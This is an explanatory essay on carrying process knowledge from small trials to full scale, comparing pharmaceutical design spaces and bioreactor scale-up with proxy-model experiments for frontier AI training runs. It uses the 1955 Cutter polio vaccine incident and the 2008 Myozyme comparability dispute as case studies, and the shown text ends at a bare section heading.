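# Transferring process knowledge from small proxy models to frontier-scale training runs

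## Design spaces, scale-up and small training runs

Scale-up is the step from a small version of a process, where trials are cheap, to the large version that makes the product. Drug makers work out how to make a medicine in flasks and small vessels, then make it in tanks that hold thousands of litres. Developers of large AI models similarly test most of their choices on small models that cost little to train, then apply what they learn to one very large training run. In both fields, the small trials yield process knowledge, which is knowledge of how a process's settings affect its output. This knowledge sometimes fails to hold at the larger size, and it is useful only when it does hold.

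Drug regulators have had to address this problem formally because they must decide whether to believe a company whose evidence comes mostly from the laboratory. They settled on precise terms, most of which also apply to AI training.

### What a design space is

*Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), the ICH guideline known as Q8(R2), defines a design space as the set of combinations of inputs and process parameters "that have been demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". (ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical requirements.) Process parameters are settings such as temperature or stirring speed. Quality is judged by critical quality attributes, which are measurable properties that must stay within set limits for the product to be acceptable. For a tablet, these typically include purity, strength and how fast the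 drug dissolves.

A design space is made up of combinations of settings because whether one setting is acceptable can depend on another. In a made-up example, a company blends a drug powder with a filler and a lubricant before pressing the mixture into tablets, and it can choose how fast the blender turns and for how long. Too few turns leave some tablets with more of the drug than others, while too many coat the grains with lubricant and make the tablets dissolve slowly. Suppose that anything from 150 to 300 turns gives good tablets. The acceptable time is then 15 to 30 minutes at 10 turns a minute, and 7.5 to 15 minutes at 20 turns a minute. A speed of 20 turns a minute and a time of 30 minutes can each produce a good batch, but together they make 600 turns and a bad one. The design space is a curved band on a chart of speed against time.

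ICH gives a similar numerical example for two unnamed parameters of a granulation step, where at least 80% of the drug must dissolve. If the first parameter is 46, the second can range from 0 to 1.5; if the second is 0.8, the first can range from 43 to 54. The company may instead propose a rectangle inside the acceptable region (44 to 53 for the first parameter, 0 to 1.1 for the second), which excludes some acceptable settings but makes operation simpler. It can't call a set of ranges a design space if it found them by varying one parameter at a time, because such tests may miss interactions between parameters, as FDA's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers* (2026) explains.

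Once a regulator has approved a design space, the company may change settings within it without asking again. Leaving it normally requires a formal change procedure. Approval therefore covers settings that the factory may never have run. *Questions and Answers on Design Space Verification* (2013), from the European and US regulators EMA and FDA, acknowledges that companies typically build an early design space from experiments at laboratory or pilot scale. ICH allows a design space to be developed at any scale, provided the applicant justifies the relevance of the small process to the production process and discusses the risks of scaling up.

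(Machine-learning researchers also speak of design spaces, usually meaning all the model designs they might try, good or bad. The drug sense is narrower, since it admits only combinations that someone has shown to work.)

### Why size changes a process

The simplest reason is geometry. If every length in a vessel grows tenfold, its surface grows a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold, so each litre has a tenth of the surface it had before. This can be dangerous for a reaction that gives off heat, because heat production rises with volume, while a vessel cooled through its walls loses heat through its surface. In *Rules of Thumb*, a column for chemical engineers, Cleaver warns that a reaction that was easy to cool in the laboratory can run away in the plant, and that this has happened "all too frequently".

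Stirring is a subtler case. Suppose an engineer scales up a tank with a rotating impeller by making every length ten times greater, so that only the impeller's rotational speed $n$ is left to choose. Three quantities might matter to the product: power per volume, which governs fine-scale turbulence; tip speed, the speed of the impeller's outer edge, which matters for materials that break under shear; and mixing time, which is how long the contents take to become uniform.

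All three follow from the impeller's rotational speed $n$ and diameter $D$. In turbulent flow, the impeller's power is proportional to $n^3D^5$ and the tank's volume to $D^3$, so power per volume is proportional to $n^3D^2$. Tip speed is proportional to $nD$. Cleaver gives a rule of thumb that the liquid is well mixed once the whole tank has passed through the impeller five times. The impeller pumps a volume proportional to $nD^3$ each second, so mixing time is proportional to $1/n$. If $D$ grows tenfold and power per volume stays constant, $n$ has to fall by a factor of $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6. Mixing time therefore rises about 4.6 times, and tip speed rises about 2.2 times (10/4.6). The University of Manchester's teaching page *Stirred-Tank Reactors* gives the same result for mixing time, an increase of just over 4.5 times for a thousandfold increase in volume.

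The same relations give the other options for a tenfold larger impeller, as multiples of the small tank's values:

| What the engineer keeps constant | Rotational speed | Tip speed | Power per volume | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per volume | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Tip speed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Mixing time | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |

No stirring speed keeps all three constant. For a thousandfold increase in volume, keeping the mixing time constant takes 100 times the power per litre, or 100,000 times the total power. Cleaver reports that engineers most often keep power per volume constant, but says this won't suit every application. The same conflict appears in real equipment. In *Design space definition for a stirred single-use bioreactor family*, which covers vessels from 50 to 2,000 litres, power per volume at a given tip speed fell as the vessels got larger.

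Rotational speed is thus a scale-dependent parameter, meaning that its effect on the product, or its best value, changes with the size of the process. A scale-independent parameter has the same effect and the same best value at every size. *Development and fine-tuning of a scale down model for process characterization studies* describes how a team had to sort its settings in this way when it built a small copy of a commercial process for growing antibody-producing cells. Temperature, acidity, dissolved oxygen and the age of the cells kept their factory set-points, and the volumes of liquid shrank in proportion. For stirring and aeration, however, the team first had to work out values from engineering considerations, then test them in trial runs against data from the commercial process.

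ICH advises describing a design space in scale-independent terms if it is meant to hold at several sizes. If shear damages the product, the company should state the limit as a shear rate rather than a stirring speed, and each plant can then calculate the stirring speed for its own tank. This is useful, but it requires knowing which physical quantity does the damage. If the product is sensitive to both shear and mixing time, restating the limits won't remove the conflict in the table.

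The small experiment also has to resemble the large one, which can mean running it worse than it could run, because the best possible small batch may be a poor guide to the large batch. Laboratory mixers are often far more powerful for their size than factory mixers. According to *Scale-up Considerations in Cosmetic Manufacture*, an engineer who gets a good result on such a mixer can find out whether the process needed all that power only by turning it down until the result suffers. Cleaver likewise suggests "down-tuning" small equipment to match the conditions of the large equipment.

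### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. (Training sets these numbers, not the developer, so they differ from the process parameters in the drug guideline.) The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. It calculates these probabilities in a stack of layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is roughly how many numbers each layer passes to the next.

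Training starts from random parameters. A computer draws a batch of text from the training data, the model predicts each next token in it, and the loss measures the average error of those predictions, so lower is better. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the cycle starts again with a fresh batch. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write the simplest version of this step as

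$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the parameters after $t$ steps, and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss on batch $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to each parameter. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The model learns slowly and wastes computing time if the rate is too small, but if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can rise sharply and never recover.

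The learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text per step) are hyperparameters, settings that the developer fixes and the model does not learn. The training recipe consists of the hyperparameters, the architecture, the data and the optimizer. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a run, commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, or 300,000 times as many.

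In the drug maker's terms, the recipe consists of the inputs and process parameters, and the trained model is the product. The model's critical quality attributes might include its loss, its scores on ability tests, or how often it helps with harmful requests. A proxy model corresponds to the laboratory batch. It is a small model trained on a scaled-down version of the recipe to learn about a larger run, called the target run.

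### Why developers choose the recipe on small models

A drug company makes many batches of the same medicine, so it can check the first full-size batches and adjust later ones, but a target run makes only one model. Lavie and colleagues describe large language models in passing as costly models "trained only once", and both money and time discourage repeat runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, the point beyond which a longer run stops making economic sense. Comparing ten learning rates at full size would take ten such runs. Developers can change a run while it is under way, for instance by going back to a saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, but this only repairs that run and doesn't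 show how different recipes compare.

So the comparisons happen beforehand, and they are a large expense. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to the final runs behind released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings in early 2026, it was 22.6% and 12.3%. The remaining 77% to 90% at each company went to other R&D.

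That remainder also pays for synthetic training data and models that the companies never released, so it is an upper limit on the share spent on experiments, not all of which were small. The figures also measure dollars, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, the final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending. Even with generous allowances for all this, developers spend heavily on working out how to train a model before the final run. Spending has also grown. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, for all purposes, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

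### What may change between the small run and the large one

Suppose, then, that a developer has mapped out on proxy models a region of recipes that give good results. The question is whether the same region gives good results in the target run, and what evidence short of the target run could settle it. Four things may change on the way up:

- The best setting may move. The ideal impeller speed falls in a larger tank if power per volume is what counts, and the ideal learning rate usually falls in a wider model, unless the developer applies rescaling rules such as µP (maximal update parametrization), whose purpose is to hold it nearly still.
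- The ranking of options may flip. A vessel cooled only through its walls is the cheaper and better choice at one litre and the wrong one at 10,000. In the same way, one dataset or architecture may beat another in small models and lose to it in large ones.
- The edge of the safe region may shift, so that a recipe that was comfortably inside it on proxy models makes the target run unstable. ICH calls this boundary the edge of failure, and does not require companies to find it.
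- The list of properties that need measuring may grow. ICH expects companies to revise their list of critical quality attributes as they learn more about the product. A large model may be able to do things, harmful ones included, that no small model could do at all.

Some of these are harder to deal with than others. A developer who suspects that the best learning rate is drifting can train at four or five sizes, plot the best value at each and extrapolate. With enough sizes, the same method can show that the gap between two datasets is narrowing and that their ranking may soon reverse. An edge of failure is harder to track this way, because a developer can learn little from a successful proxy run about how close it came to failing. If every proxy model lacks an ability, there may be no trend to extrapolate, because any measurements that were taken are all near zero.

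## Polio vaccine in 1955: a straight line extended beyond the measurements

On 12 April 1955, the US government licensed six companies to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine from poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Two weeks later, recently vaccinated children in California and Idaho were coming down with polio. Most had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, and some of its batches still contained live virus. About 400,000 people had received Cutter's vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) puts the harm at 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, including cases among people who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

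Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the disaster, notes that Cutter followed the available guidelines and released only batches that passed the recommended safety tests. The critical quality attribute was the amount of live virus left in the vaccine, but the levels that mattered were too small to measure, so confidence in the vaccine came mainly from a calculation.

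### Killing the virus without spoiling the vaccine

Salk developed the vaccine at the University of Pittsburgh. According to AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), he grew poliovirus in cultures of monkey kidney cells, killed it with formaldehyde, tested the result in monkeys and began clinical trials in 1952. The treatment had to be long enough to end the virus's ability to infect, but a maker could not simply leave the virus in formaldehyde for months to be safe, because too long a treatment would also destroy its ability to provoke immunity. *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* says that this balance proved harder to strike than it first appeared.

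*Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1956), by the government statisticians Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, describes how the factories made the vaccine. A company filtered a pool of live virus, checked that it was potent enough, added formaldehyde and kept it at 37°C for six days or more. During this process it drew samples and measured their titre, which is the dilution at which 0.5 cc (millilitres) of the fluid infects half the tissue cultures that receive it. The amount that infects half the cultures counts as one infectious dose, so a titre of one million means two million doses per cc.

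After two or three days the titre had fallen to one, meaning that even undiluted samples infected only half the cultures. Soon they infected almost none. To keep tracking the virus, the company would have had to use much larger samples or concentrate the fluid.

### From day three to day six

When Salk plotted the logarithm of the titre against time, the points for those first days fell on a straight line. Cornfield and colleagues illustrate this with a titre that drops from one million to one in 2.5 days. The logarithm falls from 6 to 0, or 2.4 a day, so after $t$ days

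$$\log_{10} T = 6 - 2.4t$$

At six days this gives $6 - 14.4 = -8.4$, or a titre of $10^{-8.4}$. The volume containing one infectious dose is 0.5 cc divided by the titre, which is about 125 million cc, or 125 million injections of 1 cc each. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that the government had released 10.5 million cc by 27 April. If the line had held, all of that vaccine would have contained less than a tenth of one infectious dose.

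Salk's own rule was stricter, recommending that the virus be treated for three times as long as the titre took to fall to one. He wrote that this gave a "margin of safety which guarantees absolute safety". In the example, that means 7.5 days of treatment and one dose in 500 billion cc.

He had a reason to trust the line besides its fit. If each virus particle reacts with formaldehyde independently, and there is plenty of formaldehyde, the same fraction of the surviving virus dies every hour. In the example the live virus halves about every three hours, which makes the logarithm fall steadily. Chemists knew this pattern well. It requires every particle to be equally exposed, however, and measurements made while most of the virus is still dying can't reveal a few particles that are not. The measurements covered six powers of ten, and the six-day figure needed another 8.4 below them. (Developers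 who use scaling laws also extend fitted lines beyond their data, though along model size or compute instead of time.)

### A small protected fraction

Suppose that a little of the virus sits inside scraps of tissue where formaldehyde can't reach it. Cornfield and colleagues give the exposed virus a starting titre of $10^6$, which falls by 2.4 powers of ten a day as before, and the protected virus a constant titre of $10^{-2}$. The protected share at the start is $10^{-2}/10^6 = 10^{-8}$, or one part in 100 million.

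At 2.5 days the exposed virus has a titre of 1 and the protected virus adds 0.01, a difference no laboratory could detect. By day six almost all the exposed virus is gone, but the protected virus remains at one dose in every 50 cc. That is 2.5 million times as much live virus as the straight line predicts, and further treatment doesn't help.

They also tried a mixture in which every particle dies, but about 6% of the virus does so more slowly, losing 1.47 powers of ten a day. Their starting values give these logarithms of the titre:

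| Day | Straight line | Protected fraction | Fast and slow groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −3.6 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| 6 | −8.4 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Volume holding one dose at day 6 | 125 million cc | 50 cc | 5,000 cc |

By day six, the mixed batch has a hundredth as much live virus as the protected-fraction batch. But an inspector who had only the first 2.5 days of data would approve the protected-fraction batch, which appears to fit the line perfectly, and worry about the mixed batch, which is visibly off it.

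These curves are invented, and Cornfield and colleagues call them highly oversimplified. But the Public Health Service had already found live virus in some real vaccine after nine days of treatment, when the example line predicts only one dose of live virus in about two trillion litres.

### What the production records showed

Cornfield and colleagues examined five successive lots from one manufacturer to see how real batches behaved. The lots combined 104 separately made components, each containing one of the three types of poliovirus. Twelve components had failed their first tissue-culture test, meaning that live virus was detected after the treatment was supposedly complete.

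If the early measurements were a good guide, these 12 should have looked different in the first days. The statisticians fitted a curve of the form $\log_{10} T = a + bt + ct^2$ to each of the 12 and to 17 of the 92 that had passed. They then compared the value at 50 hours of the last term, which measures how far the curve bends away from a straight line.

Even over the days when the company could measure the virus, 26 of the 29 curves bent upward, so a straight line would have underestimated the remaining virus. The bend averaged 0.75 among the components that passed, a 5.6-fold difference in titre, and 0.66 among those that failed. Individual values ranged from about −1.3 to 2.0 among those that passed and from −1.6 to 1.9 among those that failed. The company therefore couldn't tell from the shape of the early curve which components still held live virus.

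The sample is small and comes from a single company. Some components that passed the test may also have held live virus that it missed, which would make a real difference between the two groups look smaller. Still, a rule that was supposed to guarantee absolute safety should have separated the groups far better than it did.

Government reviewers had not seen such failures because, according to the Public Health Service, companies submitted records only for the lots they wanted to release, not for those they discarded. The full records showed only after the outbreak that inactivation "did not always follow the predicted course".

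### What a sample test can miss

A company could also test the finished vaccine by putting a sample into tissue cultures and looking for signs of live virus. This catches heavy contamination easily and light contamination badly. If particles are scattered at random at $m$ per cc, and one particle is always enough to give a positive result, a sample of $v$ cc misses them all with probability

$$e^{-mv}$$

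For a lot with 5 particles per litre, $m$ is 0.005. A 500 cc sample contains 2.5 particles on average, and $e^{-2.5}$ is 0.082, so about 8% of such lots pass. A lot with one particle per 50 cc would pass only once in about 22,000 tests. With one particle per 5,000 cc, as in the mixture of fast and slow virus, 90% of lots would pass.

Testing could not feasibly confirm the straight line's prediction of one live virus particle in 125 million cc of vaccine. To have a 95% chance of detecting contamination, a sample must be about three times the volume that contains one particle on average. That would be 375 million cc, or about 36 times all the vaccine released by 27 April.

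Trials in people had the same weakness. Before the large field trial of 1954, Salk injected about 7,500 Pittsburgh children with commercially produced vaccine and saw no worrying results. The Public Health Service later found 17 polio cases per 100,000 recipients of Cutter's vaccine within a month. At that rate, 7,500 children would have had 1.3 cases on average, with a 28% chance of none.

The calculation also assumes that the test detects every particle. Electron-microscope estimates at the time suggested that only one poliovirus particle in 30 to 60 could start an infection in a culture. If it was one in 30, a 500 cc test would miss 92% of lots with 5 particles per litre, instead of 8%. Cornfield and colleagues thought this evidence was only suggestive, and pointed out that the test only has to be at least as sensitive to the virus as a child is. Retests of Cutter's vaccine were reassuring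 on this point. Laboratories tested 16 of its 17 lots, using less than 6 litres in total for the tissue cultures and also testing some lots in monkeys. All six lots that had caused excess polio tested positive, as did two others.

After the outbreak the government required manufacturers to test more vaccine, 1,000 cc of each single-type component, in two separate tests, and 1,500 cc of the final mixture. If a component and the mixture both held 5 particles per litre, the chance of missing them in all of these tests would be below one in 100,000. If both held one particle per 5,000 cc, the chance would still be 61%. Cornfield and colleagues therefore proposed judging each lot partly by the company's record, which works only if the record includes the failures. If a company tests 4,500 cc of every lot and 80% of its lots pass, then on average at most 5 in every 100,000 cc it releases contain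 live virus. A run of 20 passes gives about 99% confidence that the true pass rate is at least 80%.

### How far scale was to blame

The Cutter case is only partly about scale-up. Salk extrapolated over time within a single batch, which would have been unsafe even in a laboratory flask if the flask held protected virus. Scientists had raised doubts about the method before factories began making licensed vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues report that Swedish researchers, including Sven Gard, presented evidence that Salk's inactivation procedure was ineffective, and that Salk did not make the changes they proposed before the 1954 trial. *The Cutter incident and the development of a Swedish polio vaccine, 1952-1957* (Axelsson, 2012) describes how the Swedes developed their own killed vaccine. In *Studies of the inactivation of poliomyelitis virus by formaldehyde*, Lycke, Melén and Wrange (1957)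 also found that inactivation departed from the straight line, whether the virus was grown on human or monkey tissue.

Problems arose as soon as production moved to factories. The standards sent to manufacturers in early 1954 drew largely on Salk's experience making the vaccine in his own laboratory. A government laboratory found live virus in two of the first six commercial lots it tested, and manufacturers found it in two more. The advisory committee delayed the field trial by four weeks, then let it go ahead after ten new batches tested negative. It stated that the possibility of live virus had fallen to a point "below which it cannot be measured by practicable laboratory procedure". That was true, but it was not evidence of how much live virus remained.

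Offit (2005), in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*, says that all five companies that released vaccine had difficulty inactivating the virus completely. He attributes Cutter's failure to poor filtration, which left cell debris that shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. This shielded virus is the protected fraction. Treanor mentions that glass filters were substituted at a critical step, a seemingly trivial change, and Prabhu (2021), in *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, reports that Offit found a change in filtration at more than one company. A laboratory that changed its filters in the same way could have had the same problem with a small batch.

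The manufacturing instructions and the testing also became less strict between the field trial and the commercial vaccine. According to Prabhu, two companies made the trial vaccine from a 55-page protocol that Salk had written, while five made the commercial vaccine from a five-page recipe that left room for different methods. For the trial, the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories all had to test each lot. After licensing, the government released most lots based on the manufacturer's paperwork, and completed its own tissue-culture tests on only about half of them.

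Comparing the companies also gives evidence against production size as the main cause. Eli Lilly's vaccine went to about 2.5 million people, six times as many as Cutter's, and the Public Health Service found no more polio among them than expected by chance. If larger production had been enough to cause the disaster, Lilly's vaccine should have been among the worst. Wyeth's vaccine may have caused some cases, but Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed the main outbreak to Cutter alone. Dhawan and colleagues report that the fault lay in two of three production pools.

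Some of this is inference, because the Public Health Service could not find the exact reasons for the live virus, as Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported. Its investigators had ruled out later contamination, so the remaining explanation was inadequate inactivation that weak tests had failed to catch. Most likely, factories introduced conditions that the straight line didn't account for, especially filtration, and the tests were too weak to reveal the problem. There is little evidence that larger batch size alone caused harm.

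The revised rules took effect on 26 May 1955. By the end of the year the government had released 37.5 million cc of vaccine under them, and no one could link any further cases to that vaccine. Cornfield and colleagues did not credit the new tests alone, because the companies had improved production at the same time.

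## Myozyme in 2008: a larger bioreactor and a different drug

Genzyme, the American company that developed Myozyme for a rare muscle disease, had moved production from 160-litre to 2,000-litre bioreactors, the tanks in which living cells grow and make the drug. Chemists could measure how the large-scale batches differed from the small-scale ones, whereas the makers of polio vaccine could not measure the traces of live virus that did the harm. The dispute over Myozyme was about whether the difference mattered to patients. European and Japanese regulators accepted the drug made in the larger bioreactors, but in April 2008 the FDA decided that it was a different product.

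### Why the sugars matter

People with Pompe disease lack working acid alpha-glucosidase, an enzyme that breaks down glycogen (a stored form of sugar) inside lysosomes, the compartments where cells digest material. Glycogen then builds up and damages the heart and other muscles. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2007), the Japanese regulator's review of Myozyme, puts the incidence at about one in 40,000. Almost all infants with the typical early form die within a year of birth, while the adult form progresses slowly.

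Myozyme is a replacement enzyme that patients receive by infusion, usually every two weeks. Genzyme put the human gene for the enzyme into hamster cells, which make a protein of 896 amino acids with sugar chains attached at seven points. The gene determines the order of the amino acids, but the cell adds the sugars, which vary from molecule to molecule and with the conditions in which the cells grow. A batch of Myozyme is therefore a mixture, and PMDA reported about 11 forms that differ in electric charge.

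The sugars affect where the enzyme goes. Some of the sugar chains carry a tag called mannose-6-phosphate. Receptors on muscle and other cells bind the tag and carry the enzyme to the lysosomes. Human cells later cut the enzyme down to a shorter, mature form that works faster but lacks the tag. Genzyme therefore sold the longer form and designed its purification process to remove the short one, even though that form would have done better on a test of enzyme activity alone.

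Other sugar chains end in sialic acid, which helps keep a protein in the blood. Enzyme with less sialic acid tends to leave the blood sooner and go to the liver, where it does nothing for muscle. So the sugar content is a plausible critical quality attribute, but it's hard to say how much it can vary before patients are worse off.

### What changed between 160 and 2,000 litres

Genzyme first made Myozyme in 30- and 60-litre vessels, then moved to 160 litres and, as demand grew, to 2,000. In an update that the patient group AMDA published, the company called such stepwise scale-up standard practice for biological drugs. The cell line and the main purification steps stayed the same.

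The two processes differed in more than volume. According to PMDA, the most important change at 2,000 litres was an extra ingredient in the seed culture, where the cells multiply before production starts. Genzyme also moved a virus-removing filter from before one purification step to after it. So if the product changed, the company couldn't assume that volume was the cause.

In laboratory tests, Genzyme found no significant difference between the two materials in their structure, breakdown products, how fast they worked, how well they bound to the mannose-6-phosphate receptor, or how readily cells from Pompe patients took them up. But it did find some differences in a non-clinical study of how the drug moves through the body, so it analysed more batches. Batches with less sialic acid gave lower total exposure in the blood. The sialic acid content of the 2,000-litre batches was within the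 same range as that of the 160-litre batches, but tended to be slightly lower.

Genzyme argued in its application to PMDA that variation within the permitted range had no major effect on how well the drug worked. All the batches had reduced glycogen to a similar extent in a test of the drug's effect, whatever their sialic acid content. Batches in earlier clinical studies had varied even more, with no reports of major differences in efficacy or safety. The glycogen result is the better evidence because it concerns what the drug is supposed to do. The clinical data were limited. The 2006 US approval, for example, rested largely on a trial of 18 infants, according to BioWorld, and a moderate difference between batches could easily go unnoticed in so few patients.

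### The FDA's decision

Europe approved the 2,000-litre product in March 2006. A month later the US approved Myozyme for all Pompe patients, but only if it was made in 160-litre bioreactors, which could not meet demand. Genzyme reserved the 160-litre product mainly for infants and children. From May 2007 it gave the 2,000-litre product free to severely ill American adults while it waited for US approval.

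On 21 April 2008 Genzyme announced that the FDA considered the two materials different products "because of differences in the carbohydrate structures of the molecules". The larger-scale material would need its own licence application, with clinical data. Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* explains that these carbohydrates are involved in the enzyme's uptake into muscle.

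Genzyme maintained that both products were effective and safe. More than 40 countries had approved the larger-scale product, and nearly 900 patients of all ages were receiving it. That much experience with such a rare disease would probably have revealed a dangerous product, but it was much less likely to reveal a slightly weaker one, because Pompe patients vary widely and nobody was comparing similar patients on the two products. The company also had money at stake, and cut its 2008 sales forecast for Myozyme by about $45 million.

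Henri Termeer, Genzyme's chief executive, called the FDA "clearly more conservative" than its European and Japanese counterparts. But the three authorities shared technical guidelines for judging a biological drug after a process change. These covered how to compare two products, but not how large a difference in sugars a Pompe patient can tolerate. Lincoln Tsang, of the UK BioIndustry Association, told Chemistry World that outcomes can differ even within one agency, because each assessment depends on someone's judgement of the data.

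### The trial that Genzyme could not supply

Genzyme already had results from a trial of the 2,000-litre material in patients with the late-onset form, and the FDA put those results to an advisory panel in October 2008. Sixty patients had received the drug and 30 a placebo. Kammerman (2008) reviewed the trial for the FDA in *Statistical Comments*. By the end of the trial, patients on the drug could walk 25 metres further in six minutes than at the start, while those on placebo walked 3 metres less. The difference was 28 metres, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 54. Lung capacity, as a percentage of the normal value, also ended up 3.4 points better on the drug than on placebo.

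The lung result held up under every test, but the walking result was fragile. Genzyme had changed the design during the trial, and had assigned patients with an algorithm that balanced the groups instead of by simple randomisation. When Kammerman took the algorithm into account, the p-value for walking rose from 0.035 to 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The trial compared the 2,000-litre product with a placebo, so even a flawless result could have shown that it worked but not that it worked as well as the 160-litre product. A panel member pointed out that no one had studied the 160-litre product in late-onset patients.

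The FDA raised the possibility of a head-to-head trial. Pink Sheet's *Genzyme Will Act Fast To Design Post-Market Myozyme Study By Review Date*, a trade-press account of the meeting, reports that Genzyme said the trial would need more than 500 patients and that the company couldn't make enough drug at the 160-litre scale to supply it.

The placebo trial allows a rough check of that figure. Its confidence interval implies that patients' changes in walking distance had a standard deviation, $\sigma$, of about 59 metres. Suppose that the new trial had to rule out a loss of half the drug's benefit, a margin $\delta$ of 14 metres. For an 80% chance of success when the products are truly equal, and a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a product that falls short by the whole margin, each group needs

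$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 59^2 \times 2.8^2}{14^2} \approx 280$$

That makes 560 patients, when the whole US had only about 2,000 people with the disease. Genzyme's estimate was reasonable. The shortage that made scale-up necessary also ruled out the most direct test of whether it had worked. (In AI training, the large model is the scarce one.)

The panel voted 16 to 1 that the trial had shown that the 2,000-litre product was effective. According to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs Myozyme 2000 L* (2008), 13 members favoured accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on provisional evidence while the company gathers more. FDA staff still held that none of the chemistry, blood-level or clinical data had established comparability. Lynne Yao, an FDA medical officer, warned that the agency had no data on the 2,000-litre product in younger patients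 and would be approving it for them "on faith".

### A restricted approval in 2010

The FDA withheld approval twice in 2009, and the sugars were not the only reason. According to BioPharm International, after the first refusal Genzyme still had to settle the design of a follow-up study and a risk-management plan, and correct problems with microbiological monitoring and equipment maintenance at its plant in Allston, Massachusetts. In November, the FDA again required Genzyme to resolve deficiencies at Allston (Genzyme, 2009). The company then sought approval for material from 4,000-litre bioreactors in Geel, Belgium.

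The FDA approved that material in May 2010 under a new name, Lumizyme. According to Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease* (2010), patients had to be at least 8 years old, with late-onset disease and no enlargement of the heart muscle. Infants stayed on the product made in the 160-litre bioreactor.

| Bioreactor | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 160 litres | Approval for all patients, April 2006 | Not the commercial scale |
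| 2,000 litres | A separate product, April 2008; free access programme for adults | Approval for all patients, March 2006 |
| 4,000 litres | Approval for a restricted group, May 2010; for all patients, August 2014 | Approval for all patients by 2009 |

The placebo trial had tested material from a 2,000-litre bioreactor, and the FDA relied on that evidence when it approved Lumizyme made at 4,000 litres. Genzyme had reported no biochemical differences between the products made at those two scales. It seems that the FDA would accept evidence from another scale when the products matched, and that in 2008 it objected to the measured difference between the products, not to the larger tank.

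### Four infants and 113 switched patients

To extend Lumizyme to infants, Genzyme planned to compare the two products directly in babies no older than 12 months who had never had the drug. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015), the company wanted to enrol 24 infants and measure the change in the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber after a year. American infants would receive the 160-litre product and infants elsewhere the 4,000-litre one, so any difference in care between countries could have looked like an effect of scale.

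The first infant joined in August 2012. Two years later, only four had received treatment, three with the 160-litre product and one with the 4,000-litre product. Genzyme then stopped the trial because the FDA had approved Lumizyme for all patients. Only two infants completed the year, both on the 160-litre product. Doctors recorded 63 adverse events in the three infants on the 160-litre product and 5 in the infant on the 4,000-litre product, but the comparison is meaningless with only one infant in a group. The European Medicines Agency wrote that "no conclusion can be drawn" about comparability.

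A separate study, ADVANCE, switched American patients from the 160-litre product to the 4,000-litre one at the same dose. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2016) gives the results. Of the 113 treated patients, 72 had the infantile form and 100 completed the first year. The median age at the switch was 3.8 years.

At that point 83.7% of patients were stable or better, with a 95% confidence interval of 75.1% to 90.2%. The other 17 had declined, most often in motor function. Twelve of 90 patients had lost at least 8 percentage points on a movement test, and five of 71 had become dependent on an invasive ventilator. Estimated survival at one year was 98.1%, and the average movement score had risen by 3.7 points.

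These results offer some reassurance that the switch didn't cause a sudden decline, but they can't show that the products were equivalent. Pompe disease can progress despite treatment, so some of the 17 patients would probably have declined anyway, and the study couldn't estimate how many because it had no comparison group that stayed on the 160-litre product. It also provided little evidence about newly diagnosed infants, since its patients had already survived an average of three years on treatment. Measuring drug levels in the blood would have tested the concern about sialic acid more directly, but these measurements were optional and only three patients provided results.

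### The FDA's finding in 2014

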